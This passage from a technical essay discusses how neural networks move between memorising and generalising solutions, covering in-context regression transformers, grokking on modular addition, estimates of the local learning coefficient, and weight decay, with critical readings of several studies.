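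Turnbull and Simon explain this order by writing the memorising solution as a sum of polynomials in the input. The parts up to degree three depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks and together approximate ridge regression. The parts of higher degree depend on finer statistics and pull predictions towards individual training tasks. Kernel methods learn the low-degree parts first, so a model that has only partly learned the memorising solution roughly performs ridge regression. In a network with fixed random features, trained by SGD on new data, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million sequences and rose again after about ten million.

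This order is still consistent with Bayesian inference. Kernel regression gives the average prediction of a Gaussian process posterior, so a Bayesian learner with the same features would also pass through ridge regression. But the order would then come from the prior's preference for some functions over others, rather than from a difference in λ.

They also tested the explanation on 12-layer transformers trained with 256 tasks. They kept the number of tasks, their mean and their covariance fixed, and changed their kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorising, and with the kurtosis removed the network continued to generalise for the whole run. The best achievable losses differed only slightly.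 Learning speed is a more natural explanation than effective dimension, which would require the same number of tasks to take many more dimensions to memorise when they have no kurtosis.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, nevertheless predicted transformer behaviour very accurately with a formula that resembles posterior odds. They give the log odds in favour of memorising, after N training steps, as

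γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here ΔL is the loss advantage of memorising and ΔK^β is its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks. On linear regression, the resulting mixture of the two solutions explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The fit was also close on two other tasks, including for combinations of training time and number of tasks not used for fitting.

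The formula implies that the network switches to memorising at

N = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is ½, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage makes the wait before memorising four times as long. Consistent with this, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the wait grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. They think networks trained on many tasks may still be moving very slowly towards memorising, whereas Gibson and colleagues expect these networks never to memorise.

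The good fit shows that a balance of loss and complexity summarises the networks' behaviour well, but not that training trades one against the other as Bayesian inference does. In Bayesian inference, the evidence from independent examples grows in proportion to their number, but in this formula it grows more slowly, at a rate fitted to the networks. The constants α and γ can therefore compensate for differences in learning speed. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate during training, which has no counterpart in a posterior, affected how closely the networks followed the formula.

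### Grokking

In the regression experiments, transformers move from a general solution to a memorising one. Grokking happens in the reverse order. A network first fits its training data, with a training loss close to zero, but does badly on new data. It learns to handle new data only much later.

The standard example is addition modulo a prime such as 53, where numbers wrap around to zero on reaching 53. There are 2,809 pairs to add, and the network trains on perhaps 40% of them. It can fit these by adjusting its weights separately for many individual pairs, or by learning a rule that covers them all. The rule should constrain fewer directions in weight space, so we expect effective dimension to fall when the network switches to it. At equal loss, the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC.

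How long the network takes to reach the simpler solution depends on the optimiser and the path through weight space. The posterior's preference for that solution does not explain the delay, because the dataset is fixed and so the posterior does not change during training. With 1,123 training pairs and an LLC difference of only 10, it always favours the simpler solution by about 10³⁰ to one.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also separates which solution the posterior prefers from when training reaches it. In its main experiment, a network with 1,024 hidden units and squaring activations learned addition modulo 53 from 100 random seeds. The learning rate was 0.0001, the batch size 128 and the weight decay 0.00001. On average, training accuracy soon reached its maximum while accuracy on new pairs remained poor. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then fell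 as accuracy on new pairs improved.

This supports the idea that the network moves to a solution of lower dimension, but the LLC estimate may partly reflect flattening, because the sampler's spring makes the estimate largely miss directions with curvature well below 0.17. The sum of the curvatures did rise and fall with the LLC estimate until the end of the transition. The estimate then kept falling while the sum rose, so general flattening cannot explain the later fall.

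The study also derives formulas for λ, but they do not show which solution is simpler. For this network, they give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. The first figure treats the hidden layer as fixed, so the two are not comparable. The second is too high for this task, because λ at a smooth solution is half the number of independent ways in which the weights can change the outputs, and 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each allow at most 74,439. The study describes its formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The evidence for a fall in effective dimension therefore comes from the sampling estimates.

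Higher learning rates shortened the delay. This is partly expected, since larger steps cover the same path in fewer passes through the data. But higher learning rates also lowered the peak LLC, which would not happen if training only followed the same path faster.

Lakkapragada also used grokking to test whether free energy predicts waiting times. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the fitted slope between the change in free energy and the waiting time was downward, but the relationship was weak, with a low R². It is unclear whether the direction confirms the hypothesis, because the formula as written implies an upward slope for a positive inverse temperature, while the explanation in words implies a downward one.

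A generalising solution need not have the lower LLC either. In a separate attempt with sine-wave data, Lakkapragada found that a wide network that memorised had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so this finding does not contradict the modular addition results, but it shows that the LLC alone cannot identify the solution that generalises.

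### The role of weight decay

Weight decay makes grokking harder to use as evidence for tie-breaking. Two solutions with the same training loss can have weights of different sizes, and weight decay then pushes the optimiser towards the solution with smaller weights. It can also lower the rank of a network's layers, as described earlier for linear networks. A fall in LLC under weight decay may therefore be due to the added penalty rather than to any bias in SGD itself.

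The effect of weight decay depends on the optimiser. Under plain SGD with the basin-selection study's settings, it would shrink a weight that received no other gradient by less than 0.1% over all 100,000 passes through the data, so weight decay alone could hardly move the network to a new solution. Adam enlarges steps when gradients are small, so the same penalty can matter far more once the training loss is close to zero.

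The estimated LLC can fall without weight decay. Carroll and colleagues used none when training their regression transformers, yet the estimates for all of them declined together late in training.

### Stages where loss and LLC both fall

Carroll and colleagues' LLC estimates during training give mixed support to the ordering claim, that loss falls while effective dimension rises. For some of the smaller values of M with a passing phase, the estimate jumped at about the time the network began to leave ridge regression, as the claim predicts. For larger values, the jump was weaker or absent, perhaps because the estimate's general decline hid it.

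Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, examined such declines more closely. They tracked the estimated LLC of a language model with about 3 million weights and a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights that received a new task for every sequence. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in behaviour or structure within each stage.

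| Network | Steps | Main change | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learns which word tends to follow the current one | Rises |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases | Rises |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Develops attention to the previous word | Falls |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Learns to continue patterns from earlier in the text | Rises |
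| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to answer zero regardless of the examples | Rises |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Rises |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights near the output shrink to zero | Falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers | Falls |

Each network also had a fifth stage, in which the researchers found no significant change. Other random seeds produced similar stages. Because the researchers searched for changes after choosing the boundaries, the match between LLC and behaviour is less striking than if they had predicted it. The LLC also requires the weights to be at a minimum, and they may not have been.

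Even so, the regression transformer is a counterexample to the ordering claim as a general rule. In the two stages when its estimated LLC fell, its predictions kept improving on typical sequences and worsened only on unusually large inputs, which are rare in the training data. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall, because the output no longer depends on many of the other weights. For the language model, they suspect an interaction between attention heads but do not identify the cause.

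They acknowledge that existing theories, including those of deep linear networks and Bayesian transitions, do not account for these stages. If the regression transformer's later weights have both lower loss and lower LLC, the growing amount of data cannot explain why the network passed through the more complex solution first.
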